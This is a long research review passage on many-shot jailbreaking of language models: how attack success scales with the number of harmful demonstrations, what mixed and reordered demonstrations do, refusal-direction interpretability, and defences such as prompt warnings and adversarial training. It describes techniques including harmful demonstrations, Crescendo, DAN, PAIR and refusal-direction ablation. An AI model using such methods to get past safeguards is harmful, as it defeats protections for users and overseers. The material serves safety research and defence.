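| Curve | Toy models, all points | Toy models, forecast from first 5% of points | Seven instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
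| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |

Across the seven Gemma and Llama models, which had 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, most of the differences between curves were not statistically significant. All four curves describe the data about equally well, so a good fit is not evidence that the models are Bayesian. Arora and colleagues say the same about their results.

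The Bayesian curve's clearest advantage was in forecasting later results from the first 5% of the points. This would be its most useful property for safety testing, because a developer could run a few short prompts and predict the result of a long one. However, the advantage was observed in toy models before any fine-tuning, and it may not hold for a chat model that has learned to refuse.

### Replications on Llama 3.1 and in Italian

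Ackerman and Panickssery repeated the measurement on Llama 3.1 8B with up to 48 demonstrations and again found a power law. Prompts with 4 demonstrations mostly failed, while the longest prompts often succeeded. In their tests, training aimed at this attack could flatten the curve, which Anil and colleagues had not achieved. The replication used a public model from another company but isn't fully independent, because Panickssery also co-wrote the original study.

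In *Compromesso! Italian Many-Shot Jailbreaks Undermine the Safety of Large Language Models*, Pernisi, Hovy and Röttger (2024) tested the attack in Italian. They assembled 418 unsafe questions from two English datasets, had an unguarded model answer them, and translated the pairs. They tried 1 to 64 demonstrations on six small open models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, two Gemma models and two Qwen 1.5 models. A GPT-4 classifier judged the replies and agreed with a human on 99% of 300 cases.

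Negative log-likelihood fell with more demonstrations in all six models, with diminishing returns. A power law would produce this general shape, but Pernisi and colleagues did not fit one. The average share of unsafe replies rose from 68% with one demonstration to 84% with 32, but the smaller Gemma model's rate dropped at 32 because the model began to produce nonsense, which the classifier counted as safe.

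The tests started at one demonstration, with no rate for the bare question, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 68% came from the demonstration and how much from weak safeguards in Italian. The next 31 demonstrations multiplied the average odds of an unsafe reply by only about 2.5.

Llama 3, Mistral and the Gemma models gave many unsafe replies after very few demonstrations, while the Qwen models gave fewer at first but their rate rose more steeply as demonstrations were added. Pernisi and colleagues suggest that Qwen's multilingual design may have protected it, but two models from one family are too few to establish this. The Llama 3 result contrasts with the English tests by Zheng and colleagues, in which the same size of Llama 3 resisted eight plain demonstrations. The two studies differed in language, questions and judge, so the contrast can't be attributed to language alone.

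### The first ten demonstrations

The power law is least reliable for the small numbers of examples used in few-shot attacks. Anil and colleagues report that the scores form a straight line on logarithmic axes only "with enough shots". The formula also can't be applied to a prompt with no demonstrations, because $n^{-\alpha}$ becomes infinite at $n = 0$.

Their bounded power law avoids this problem:

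$$\mathrm{NLL}(n) = C\left(1+\frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha}+K$$

The new constant $n_c$ marks roughly where the curve starts to fall steadily. Well below it, more demonstrations change the score little, and well above it, the formula behaves like the ordinary power law. Anil and colleagues found that this version fitted well even for small $n$ when they tested models of different sizes on the psychopathy questions. But in the toy models of Arora and colleagues, it was the worst of the four curves at forecasting from early points. The extra constant helps the formula fit the start of a curve that has already been measured, but a few early points may not be enough to determine its value.

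The other curves differ over the same range. In the ordinary power law with $C = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the second demonstration lowers the score by 2.9 and the tenth by only 0.17. The Bayesian curve can stay almost flat at first, then fall by an equal amount with each demonstration before levelling off. Vicuna's early results look more like the power law, because its first demonstration had an outsized effect on the odds. GPT-4's steep rise between five and ten demonstrations looks more like the delayed start of the Bayesian curve. Neither comparison is exact, because both models' results are success rates rather than probabilities of fixed answers.

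Claude 2.0's success rates can't show which of the curves is right, because with eight or fewer demonstrations each category produced between zero and three harmful replies out of 256, which is consistent with all of them. A useful test would measure negative log-likelihood for every number of demonstrations from zero to ten, on several chat models, with the same requests and layout.

Differences between models are also largest in this range. With one demonstration, the small models tested in Italian gave unsafe replies 68% of the time on average, while Claude 2.0, tested in English, gave them at most 1.2% of the time with eight. The intercept strongly affects such results, and it varies with the model's training, the kind of request and the layout of the prompt. The exponent matters more for longer prompts, so a short test can rank models incorrectly for those prompts. For example, suppose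 one model has $C = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ and another has $C = 15$ and $\alpha = 0.7$, with $K = 0$ for both. The second model is harder to attack with five demonstrations, but the curves cross at about eight. With fifty demonstrations, the chance of the harmful answer is 38% for the second model and 24% for the first.

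## Experiments on what models learn from the demonstrations

The scaling curves came from prompts with only harmful demonstrations, so they can't show which feature of a demonstration makes a model comply. The model may be reacting to an assistant that helps with crimes, or just to one that does whatever the user asks. Telling these apart requires prompts that mix harmful and benign demonstrations in known proportions.

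Sihui Dai and Mann Patel of the bank Capital One ran this experiment for a 2026 workshop paper, *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*

### Three hypotheses and how to separate them

Let $N_h$ be the number of harmful demonstrations in the prompt, $N_b$ the number of benign ones, and $P$ the chance that the model complies with the harmful request at the end.

Under the first hypothesis, the model learns from any compliant answer, harmful or not, that the assistant does what it is told. Then $P = f(N_b + N_h)$, so replacing an answer about fraud with one about cooking does not change $P$.

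Under the second hypothesis, only demonstrations of compliance with harmful requests affect $P$, so $P = f(N_h)$. A chat model already answers questions about cooking, so a demonstration of such an answer gives it no new information.

In the third, benign and harmful examples can both affect $P$, but differently, so $P = f(N_b, N_h)$. Benign examples might raise harmful compliance by making the model more cooperative in general, which Dai and Patel call amplification, or lower it by reinforcing the model's usual role as a helpful but cautious assistant, which they call dilution.

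Two comparisons can separate the hypotheses. The first keeps the total number of examples fixed and varies the harmful share. If any compliance counts, a prompt with 4 harmful and 12 benign examples should work as well as one with 12 harmful and 4 benign. The second keeps the number of harmful examples fixed and adds benign ones. If only harmful compliance counts, the added examples should make no difference. A higher attack success rate would suggest amplification, and a lower one would suggest dilution.

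### The models, the requests and the judge

The four models, all with public weights, were Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B from the Allen Institute for AI, Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Dai and Patel tested each model on 1,404 harmful requests from HarmBench and two other collections. They ran every request twice with different random demonstrations, for 2,808 replies per condition. The demonstrations appeared as earlier turns of the conversation, with the benign ones first except in tests of order. A copy of GPT-OSS-20B with its refusals removed generated the answers in the demonstrations.

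The compliance rate is the share of replies that a classifier called WildGuard did not classify as refusals, so vague, harmless or irrelevant answers count as compliance. Even with no demonstrations, the rate was 33.8% for Llama, 22.4% for Gemma, 15.7% for OLMo and 10.3% for GPT-OSS-20B. Some of the replies counted as compliance may be safe answers to borderline requests. Comparisons of one model's rates across conditions are more reliable than the rates themselves, provided WildGuard makes similar errors in each condition.

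### The mix of examples

The first comparison used prompts with 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 demonstrations, of which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% were harmful. Compliance generally rose with the harmful share in Llama, OLMo and Gemma, and a chi-squared test showed statistically significant differences for all three models at every prompt length. The first hypothesis is therefore wrong for these models, both in few-shot attacks with only four demonstrations and in long prompts.

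Harmful requests may differ from ordinary conversation in length, wording or topic, and the models might be responding to those differences instead of to harmfulness. Dai and Patel checked this with two other sets of benign examples. One contained harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The other contained harmful requests that a language model had rewritten as harmless ones, keeping their general sentence structure. Llama and Gemma still distinguished harmful from benign examples at every prompt length. OLMo did too, except that its result for the sensitive-sounding requests with four demonstrations did not meet the paper's significance threshold. The models therefore probably respond to whether a request is harmful, and not just to its style.

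The paper also rejects the first hypothesis for GPT-OSS-20B, but the evidence is mixed. The differences were significant at most of the longer prompt lengths when the benign set was ordinary conversation, but not at any length when it was the rewritten requests. The model barely responded to demonstrations of any kind, so there was little effect for the test to detect.

For the second comparison, the prompts contained 8, 16 or 32 harmful demonstrations and a varying number of benign ones. The team fitted a logistic regression,

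$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\ln(N_h+1) + \beta_2\ln(N_b+1)$$

in which $\beta_2$ measures the effect of the benign examples. A negative value means that they reduce harmful compliance. The last column of the table converts the coefficient into the change in the odds of compliance when 31 benign examples join a prompt that had none.

| Model | $\beta_2$ | Result | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
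| Gemma 4 31B | −0.20 | Dilution | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.18 | Dilution | 0.54 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.01 | No detectable effect | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.03 | Slight amplification | 1.12 |

For Gemma, a compliance rate of 50% would drop to about 33%. For GPT-OSS-20B, a rate of 10% would rise to about 11%. That increase is also statistically fragile, because its p-value of 0.011 meets the usual threshold of 0.05 but not the stricter 0.0083 that the paper used for its first hypothesis.

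OLMo showed no detectable effect, and its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for $\beta_2$ of roughly −0.026 to +0.003. Within that interval, 31 benign examples would reduce the odds of compliance by at most about 9%, so the second hypothesis is close to correct for OLMo even if it isn't exactly true.

Diluting the harmful demonstrations with benign ones reversed the attack's effect on Llama. With 16 harmful and 48 benign demonstrations, Llama complied about 10 percentage points less often than with no demonstrations.

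Dai and Patel suggest that benign examples remind these models of their "helpful and harmless" role. The model may instead respond to an average over the demonstrations rather than a running total, as in the simplified attention model that Anil and colleagues used to explain their power law. Benign examples would then pull the average down without the model inferring anything about its role. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations, and neither explains why OLMo shows no dilution.

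Dai and Patel also ask whether a developer could use benign examples as a defence. Their results suggest this would do little to protect OLMo or GPT-OSS-20B. It might help Llama and Gemma, but Dai and Patel didn't test it.

### Which results contradict the mixture theory

The mixture theory is consistent with the first test, since it predicts that harmful and benign compliance will have different effects. It explains the dilution result less well. Under the theory, benign examples can have no effect, as in OLMo, or help the attacker a little, depending on how the harmful and safe parts differ. In Llama and Gemma, however, they hindered the attacker.

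Wei and colleagues' theory can accommodate dilution if it gives up the idea that ordinary helpfulness is neutral. One way is to drop the assumption that requests are equally likely under both parts. A conversation full of cooking questions might then be evidence that it is an ordinary conversation, and so evidence for the safe part. Suppose each harmful example adds $\Delta$ to the log-odds of the harmful part and each benign one subtracts $\delta$. After both kinds,

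$$\ln\frac{w}{1-w} = \ln\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} + N_h\Delta - N_b\delta$$

Llama fell below its no-demonstration rate with 16 harmful and 48 benign examples, which requires $48\delta > 16\Delta$. With 32 of each it was 7 points above that rate, which requires $32\delta < 32\Delta$. So a benign example's weight, $\delta$, would have to be between a third and all of a harmful example's weight, $\Delta$. That is surprisingly large, because both parts should be likely to produce the benign answer, which would make it weak evidence for either.

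### The order of the examples

The equation above also implies that order doesn't matter, because it depends only on example counts. Dai and Patel tested this with 32 harmful and 32 benign demonstrations in five arrangements. The harmful ones came first, last or in the middle, alternated with the benign ones, or appeared at random positions.

The harmful examples had the most effect when they were nearest the final question. The gap between the most and least effective arrangements was about 35 percentage points for Gemma, 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo. Putting the harmful examples first or in the middle produced nearly identical rates. Both arrangements had benign examples just before the question, so the most recent examples seem to matter more than the exact order of the earlier ones.

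This contradicts the mixture theory in all three models. A modified version could give older examples less weight, but then the number of harmful demonstrations alone would no longer predict the result.

The test used 64 demonstrations of up to 2,000 characters each, so the earliest ones could be tens of thousands of words away from the question. Distances vary much less in a prompt with five examples, and it is unknown whether order has a similar effect there.

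Refusal examples follow a similar pattern. Chen and colleagues placed a single refusal at different positions in a many-shot prompt for Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on HarmBench. They report an attack success rate of 63.5% without the refusal, 58.0% with it at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it after the final question. These figures should be read with some caution because the paper gives 63.5% as the rate for 32 demonstrations in one place and for 64 in another.

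The last of those figures may reflect more than position. When the refusal example comes after the attacker's question, the prompt ends with a complete exchange in which the assistant has just refused, so the model is continuing a different conversation from the one the attacker wrote. Comparing the start with the middle is a cleaner test, since the attacker's question comes last in both cases, and that comparison still favours the later position.

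### Copying the format while refusing

A model can copy a demonstration's layout and the way its answer begins, whether or not it also copies the decision to comply. To measure this copying separately from compliance, Dai and Patel began every demonstrated answer in the same way, with either a neutral label or a phrase that signals willingness to help. They then recorded whether the model's reply started the same way and whether it was a refusal.

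Llama often followed the demonstrated format even when it refused. In prompts with 32 harmful and 32 benign examples, 86.9% of its refusals began with the neutral label and 51.5% with the willing phrase, as though it was about to help. Gemma used the willing phrase in 52.1% of its compliant replies but only 0.1% of its refusals. OLMo fell between Llama and Gemma, and GPT-OSS-20B usually gave a standard refusal that ignored the demonstrated format.

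Llama also copied the format, adopting the neutral label in 86–92% of replies, whether a quarter, a half or three-quarters of the demonstrations were harmful. Over the same range, its compliance rate rose from about 10 points below the no-demonstration level to 17 points above it. Copying the format and complying are separate behaviours in this model, since it can copy the format in most replies while complying less often than it does without demonstrations.

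Dai and Patel attribute the difference between the models to their refusal mechanisms. They propose that refusal in Gemma overrides everything the model has picked up from the prompt, while refusal in Llama leaves the learned format in place. A more modest explanation is that Gemma was trained to refuse in a few fixed ways, so its refusals don't start with an opening copied from the demonstrations. The published measurements are consistent with both explanations.

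The Llama result contradicts the mixture theory's second assumption, that each part of the model does not depend on earlier turns, because a refusal that copies its opening from the demonstrations depends on them. The willing phrase affected compliance as well as wording. It raised the compliance rate in Llama and OLMo and lowered it by about 20 points in Gemma.

Llama's mixed replies are also relevant to GCG, which relies on the model continuing to comply after a compliant opening. Llama often produced such an opening and then refused. A high probability of a compliant opening is therefore weak evidence that the model will comply, at least for Llama in this setting.

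### Drift away from the region associated with refusal

Behavioural experiments show how the replies change, but several internal processes could produce the same change. The study by Chen and colleagues, which described the attack as temporary fine-tuning, is the most direct attempt to observe the internal process when the demonstrations are harmful.

They first ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on harmful and harmless prompts shown alone and recorded the activations at the last token. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to project the activations onto two dimensions, where the two kinds of prompt were separate. The drift they reported is the movement of one harmful request from the harmful region to the harmless one, measured after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful demonstrations.

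The range of 1 to 16 demonstrations makes this study unusually relevant to few-shot attacks, but its evidence is correlational. The team changed the prompt and measured how the activations shifted, but never altered the activations directly to test whether the model would then comply. The drift could cause compliance or be one of several changes that accompany it.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with benign demonstrations. These might also move the request towards the harmless region, because they make the prompt as a whole look more harmless. If they did so in Llama, the drift could not explain compliance by itself, because benign demonstrations made Llama comply less in Dai and Patel's tests. Running the same measurement on mixed prompts would settle this.

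The attack success rates raise a second problem. Chen and colleagues say that after 16 demonstrations the activations lie entirely on the harmless side, and that this bypasses refusal. But in their own tests, many-shot jailbreaking with 32 demonstrations succeeded against Qwen2.5 7B on only 22.0% of HarmBench requests according to one part of the paper, and 39.5% according to another. Either crossing the boundary isn't enough to make the model comply, or the request they tracked was easier to jailbreak than most.

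Their explanation of the refusal defence also conflicts with how these models process text. They argue that a refusal placed after the question pulls the question's representation back towards the harmful region. But the models process text from left to right, so later text can't change the activations of earlier text. The added refusal may still change the reply through the activations from that point on, but it can't correct how the network has already represented the question.

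### The refusal direction

Causal evidence about refusal comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took the average activation on harmful instructions and subtracted the average on harmless ones:

$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}$$

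The result is a direction in activation space. The researchers computed it at many places in the network and kept the version that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts.

Erasing this direction from the models' activations stopped them from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Erasing the direction barely affected general ability. In the largest model of each family, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by no more than 1.4 points.

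Because these experiments intervene on the activations, they show that the direction affects refusal rather than merely correlating with it. But Arditi and colleagues tested no harmful demonstrations, so they didn't show that the few-shot attack works by suppressing the direction.

The study's closest evidence comes from testing one optimized suffix on 128 harmful requests. The suffix reduced activation along the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B to about the level seen for harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The attention heads that contributed most to this direction normally attended to the harmful request, but they shifted to the optimized suffix when it was present. This part of the study only measures activations, and it covers one suffix on one small model.

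Harmful demonstrations could work in a similar way, by filling the prompt with text that draws attention away from the final request. But their content must also matter, because benign demonstrations fill the prompt too, and they had the opposite effect in Llama and Gemma.

Models can also refuse without this direction. After Arditi and colleagues removed it from Llama 2 7B, the model complied with 79.9% of HarmBench requests without a system message, but with only 22.6% when given the official safety message. Qwen 7B complied at similar rates with and without its much shorter system message. In Llama 2, at least, text in the prompt can therefore produce refusals without this direction, and it may also be able to remove refusals without suppressing the direction.

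Later work found more than one direction involved in refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for recognizing harm and for refusing, so a model can still represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppresses the refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those over safety and those because the model lacks an ability. It found a different direction for each, but adding any of them had much the same effect on behaviour.

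Chen and colleagues measured drift on a map that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Because a chat model usually refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones, the drift could mean either that the model no longer represents the request as harmful, or that it still does but has stopped preparing to refuse.

Other jailbreaks can suppress a model's harmfulness signal, its refusal signal, or both. *HARC* (2026) measured the two signals while a model read three kinds of attack. DAN, a role-playing prompt, suppressed the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR suppressed the harmfulness signal but activated the refusal signal. CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task, suppressed both. With DAN and PAIR, both signals were strong once the model was writing its answer, apparently too late to stop it.

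This comparison is correlational and doesn't include harmful demonstrations. Repeating it with harmful demonstrations would test whether they leave the harmfulness signal intact, as DAN does. If they do, a developer could monitor that signal to catch attacks that the model fails to refuse.

### Late layers that copy false demonstrations

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) located a part of the network through which a simpler kind of bad demonstration affects the final answer. They gave language models text-classification tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative, with demonstrations whose labels were systematically wrong. The models tended to repeat the error on the final question.

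The researchers decoded a prediction from every layer, instead of only the last, to find where incorrect demonstrations began to reduce accuracy. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same after correct and incorrect demonstrations. The two then diverged sharply at what the paper calls a critical layer, after which the incorrect demonstrations made the predictions worse. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, the divergence came between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every task.

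Removing the later layers' contributions raised GPT-J's average accuracy after incorrect demonstrations from 37% to 48% and lowered its accuracy after correct ones by less than two points. Most of the accuracy loss from incorrect demonstrations came from attention heads in the later layers that attended to the labels of similar examples and copied them. Halawi and colleagues switched off five of these heads, about 1% of the total, and the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect demonstrations shrank by an average of 38.9% across 14 datasets. Switching off five random heads had little effect.

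This is causal evidence that a few components cause much of the effect of bad examples, but it is not evidence about jailbreaks, because none of the experiments involved harmful requests that a model had to refuse, and most of the models were not instruction-tuned. The answers were also single labels that an attention head could copy directly, whereas a harmful answer to a new request can't simply be copied from demonstrations that answer other requests.

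The finding may be more relevant to the format experiment, which did involve copying. Llama may have copied the demonstrated opening and still refused because heads of this kind did the copying while a separate process led to the refusal. Nobody has switched off these heads in Llama to check.

With 40 examples, GPT-J's accuracy fell by 28 percentage points when all the labels were wrong and by 12 points when half were wrong. The correct examples apparently counteracted some of the influence of the incorrect ones, much as benign examples did in the mixed demonstrations given to Llama and Gemma. However, halving the share of wrong labels also halved their number, so this isn't a direct test of dilution.

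Halawi et al. and Chen et al. suggest different accounts of what goes wrong. If harmful demonstrations work like false labels, the early layers should still represent the request as harmful, and the demonstrations should affect only later layers. If the demonstrations change how the model represents the request itself, the difference might appear in earlier layers. Measuring the harmfulness direction at every layer, with and without demonstrations, would help distinguish these possibilities.

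### Demonstrations as accumulating evidence

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Eric Bigelow, Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues tried to connect the behavioural and internal evidence. Activation steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations, as in the refusal experiments. The researchers propose that demonstrations supply evidence for a way of behaving, while steering changes how likely that behaviour was to begin with.

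In their formula, the log-odds of the demonstrated behaviour after $N$ examples are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ reflects the model's starting tendency, $m$ is the strength of the steering and $a$ is its effect per unit. The last term is the accumulated evidence; $\gamma$ sets its size and $\alpha$ makes later examples count for less. If $\alpha$ were zero, every example would count equally, as in the mixture theory. The paper sometimes describes the evidence as growing with the logarithm of $N$, but its fitted curve uses this power of $N$.

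With the invented values $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the chance of the behaviour without steering is about 1% after one example, 5% after four, 50% after 16 and 92% after 32.

The number of examples needed to reach 50% is

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

In the invented example, steering that adds 3 to the log-odds lowers this number from 16 to 4, and steering that subtracts 3 raises it to 36.

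Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with up to 128 demonstrations. Each demonstration was a yes-or-no answer that matched one of five personas, such as psychopathy or moral nihilism. On data held out from the fitting, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. Its predictions of the 50% points had a correlation of 0.97.

The experiment gives causal evidence that changing the activations shifts the learning curve, because the researchers set the steering strength themselves. The belief interpretation is less secure. A formula with four fitted constants can describe an S-shaped curve even if the network does not perform Bayesian inference, and this formula fitted averages better than individual results. Steering also worked in only one or a few layers, had no clear effect in some other models, and had unpredictable effects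 when it was too strong.

The demonstrations included harmful personas, but no one asked the model to help with a harmful request. The answers were single words, so the results have the same weakness as Anil and colleagues' personality tests. The formula also depends only on the number of examples, so it can't reproduce the order effects that Dai and Patel found.

A useful experiment would be to strengthen the refusal direction by a known amount and measure how many more harmful demonstrations an attacker then needs. If the refusal direction acts like a change in the model's starting tendency, the formula should predict the increase.

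## Which models resist, and what training made the difference

Some recent models barely respond to harmful demonstrations, while others comply far more often after seeing a few. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, GPT-OSS-20B kept a low compliance rate with up to 128 demonstrations, but Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B did not. All four models have public weights, so the differences most likely come from the models rather than a company's filters.

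### Resistance to a few demonstrations

Dai and Patel plotted the compliance rates for four and eight demonstrations without giving the numbers, but they reported the p-values of their chi-squared tests. The p-values allow a rough estimate of how much each model's compliance differed between prompts with only benign demonstrations and prompts with only harmful ones. The estimates below assume that compliance changed linearly with the share of harmful demonstrations, and that its average equaled the model's rate with no demonstrations.

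| Model | No-demonstration rate | Estimated gap, 4 demonstrations | Estimated gap, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.4% | 14 points | 27 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.8% | 12 points | 19 points |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 15.7% | 4 points | 7 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | none detectable | 3 points |

With four demonstrations, the GPT-OSS-20B result is about what chance would produce. The 3-point difference with eight demonstrations may not be a rise, because a chi-squared test shows that rates differ but not in which direction. For Gemma and Llama, the table overstates how much harmful demonstrations raise compliance, because benign demonstrations lower it in both models, which widens the gap between the two conditions.

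Surprisingly, Gemma responded more strongly to the demonstrations than Llama 3.1 8B, even though it is newer, has about four times as many parameters and refused more of the bare requests. In prompts of 64 demonstrations with the harmful ones last, Gemma complied with 51.1% of requests when a quarter of the demonstrations were harmful and 68.3% when three-quarters were. Llama's rates were about 23% and 51%. A developer who tested only bare requests would have wrongly expected Gemma to resist this attack better than Llama.

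GPT-OSS-20B resists the attack, but not completely. By the same estimation method, its compliance differed by about 9 points between prompts with 128 benign demonstrations and prompts with 128 harmful ones when the benign demonstrations were ordinary conversation. The difference was not detectable when the benign demonstrations were the rewritten requests.

A copy of the model with its refusals removed wrote the answers in the demonstrations, and their style was close to the model's own, so neither inability nor an unfamiliar style explains the model's resistance. This resistance does little to protect a model with public weights, because anyone who can remove its refusals doesn't need demonstrations.

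### Closed models and other attacks

Chen and colleagues included two closed models in their tests, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used 32 harmful demonstrations, which makes the attack many-shot by the usual convention. They also ran two multi-turn attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming. The table gives the attack success rates on HarmBench without added defences.

| Model | Harmful demonstrations | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
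|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 77.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 48.8% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 46.0% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 57.0% | 36.4% |

The closed models look far more resistant to demonstrations than the two small open ones. The comparison gives no rates for requests without demonstrations, so even the 10% may not be due to the attack. GPT-4 complied with 10% of HarmBench's standard requests without any attack, though a different judge scored it. More demonstrations seem to have helped the attacker only a little. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 reached 10.7% and 12.1% with 256 demonstrations.

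GPT-4o's resistance did not carry over to the other attacks. It complied with X-Teaming more often than Llama 3.1 8B did, and Crescendo succeeded against it every time on AdvBench. Whatever training or filtering protects GPT-4o from a list of harmful examples is evidently much less effective against a conversation that approaches the request indirectly.

The same split appears in a newer model, GPT-5.4. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (Polyakov and Kuznetsov, 2026) reports that plain question-and-answer demonstrations never succeeded against it, while a reframed version of the attack succeeded in 24% of attempts on HarmBench. Polyakov and Kuznetsov work for Adversa AI, a security firm with a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable.

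They take the zero success rate as a sign that developers have hardened frontier models against plain demonstrations. That may be true, but the test is too small to show it. Each condition in that part of the study had 50 attempts spread over only five requests, and even if all 50 were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 6%. The study also used few demonstrations, with three harmful examples in its basic set-up and five in its final one. Five were not enough for the attack to work on GPT-4 either, although ten often were. GPT-5.4 could therefore be much more resistant than GPT-4 or about equally resistant.

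The result on the variant matters more to a developer than the result on the plain attack. The plain attack was published first and is the easiest to train against, so a model may resist it only because its training data included something similar. In 2024, Llama 2 also resisted the plain attack but not strengthened versions.

### The model and the filters around it

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 as hosted services, so filters on the prompt or the reply may explain part of these models' low attack success rates.

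*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) left out most hosted models for this reason, but included Gemini 1.5 Pro because Google lets users switch its filters off. Running the same test with and without the filters is the cleanest way to separate the two sources of resistance, but outsiders can rarely do it.

Some filters stop this attack much better than others. As expected, a perplexity filter did little against fluent demonstrations in Chen and colleagues' tests. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the attack's success rate on HarmBench from 63.5% to 56.5%.

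Adding text to the prompt can work much better, depending on what the text is and where it goes. Anil and colleagues tried two such defences on Claude 2.0 against 205 demonstrations about deception. Examples of refusals at the start of the prompt lowered the attack's success rate from 61% to 54%, while a written warning before and after the attacker's text lowered it to 2%. Chen and colleagues found a similar contrast on Llama 3.1 8B. Ten safety examples in the prompt lowered the rate from 63.5% to 55.0%, far less than the single refusal after the final question did.

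In both studies the defence that worked put text after the attacker's prompt. This fits the finding that the most recent examples have the most influence. The warning appeared both before and after the prompt and was worded differently from the refusals, so its success can't be attributed to position alone.

Such defences can have side effects. Anil and colleagues did not measure how their warning affects ordinary use, but they say that someone should. Chen and colleagues found that their refusal example had only small side effects. With it, Llama 3.1 8B refused 9.2% of the harmless requests in one test of excessive caution, up from 9.0%, and its scores on seven general benchmarks fell by half a point or less.

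Adding safety examples to a defensive system prompt can make it less effective. According to *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, the examples strengthen prompts that give the model a role but weaken prompts that describe its task. Developers who combine the two defences should therefore test them together.

None of these measures binds someone who runs Llama or Gemma on their own machine, where only the model's training is left.

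### What preference optimization changed in OLMo

Developers usually release only the finished model, so outside researchers can't tell which stage of training made it resistant. The Allen Institute for AI also publishes intermediate versions of OLMo, which let Dai and Patel repeat their experiment with mixed demonstrations at three points in training.

The first version had gone through only supervised fine-tuning. The second had also gone through direct preference optimization, and the final version added reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

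The researchers put 8, 16 or 32 harmful demonstrations in the prompt, added varying numbers of benign ones, and estimated the effect of the benign ones with the same logistic regression as before. The last column again shows the effect of adding 31 benign demonstrations.

| Version of OLMo 3.1 32B | Coefficient for benign demonstrations | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | +0.092 | 1.37 |
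| After preference optimization | −0.011 | 0.96 |
| Final version | −0.012 | 0.96 |

After supervised fine-tuning, answers to harmless questions in the prompt made the model more willing to answer harmful ones. This would be expected if the model had partly learned a general rule that the assistant does what the user asks. The effect was no longer detectable after preference optimization, and the coefficient was almost the same in the final version.

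A plausible explanation is that supervised fine-tuning shows the model only what to do. A model that imitates thousands of helpful answers and some refusals may associate helpfulness with compliance in general. Preference pairs can contrast a compliant answer with a refusal of the same request, which shows the model more directly where helpfulness should stop. Dai and Patel don't test this explanation, and they leave open whether the change in behaviour reflects a change in how the model represents harmful requests.

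The comparison also can't separate the effect of the method from that of the data. If the preference stage included many more safety examples than the supervised stage, further supervised fine-tuning on similar examples might have had the same effect. The comparison also covers only one model, trained once. The abstract calls preference optimization "the critical training stage", which is too strong for this evidence. The wording in the body of the paper, that it "coincides with" the change, is better.

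Preference optimization removed the influence of the benign demonstrations but not of the harmful ones. The final version of OLMo still complied more often as the share of harmful demonstrations rose. Its last stage of reinforcement learning reduced overall compliance on prompts with 32 harmful demonstrations, although Dai and Patel describe nothing in that stage aimed at the attack.

### Training on examples of the attack

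In 2024, Anil and colleagues tried two ways of making a model resist the attack by showing it the attack during training and rewarding it for refusing.

In the first, they used supervised fine-tuning on harmless replies to prompts with up to ten harmful demonstrations, then tested the model with up to 30. In the second, they started with a version of Claude Instant that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning and replaced the usual safety prompts in that stage with attack prompts, again with up to ten demonstrations. A preference model (a second network that scores replies) penalized harmful replies.

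Like ordinary safety training, both methods raised the intercept of the power law and left the exponent about the same. Increasing the share of attack prompts to as much as half the training mix made no qualitative difference. Anil and colleagues conclude that such training delays the point at which the attack starts to work but does not prevent the attack.

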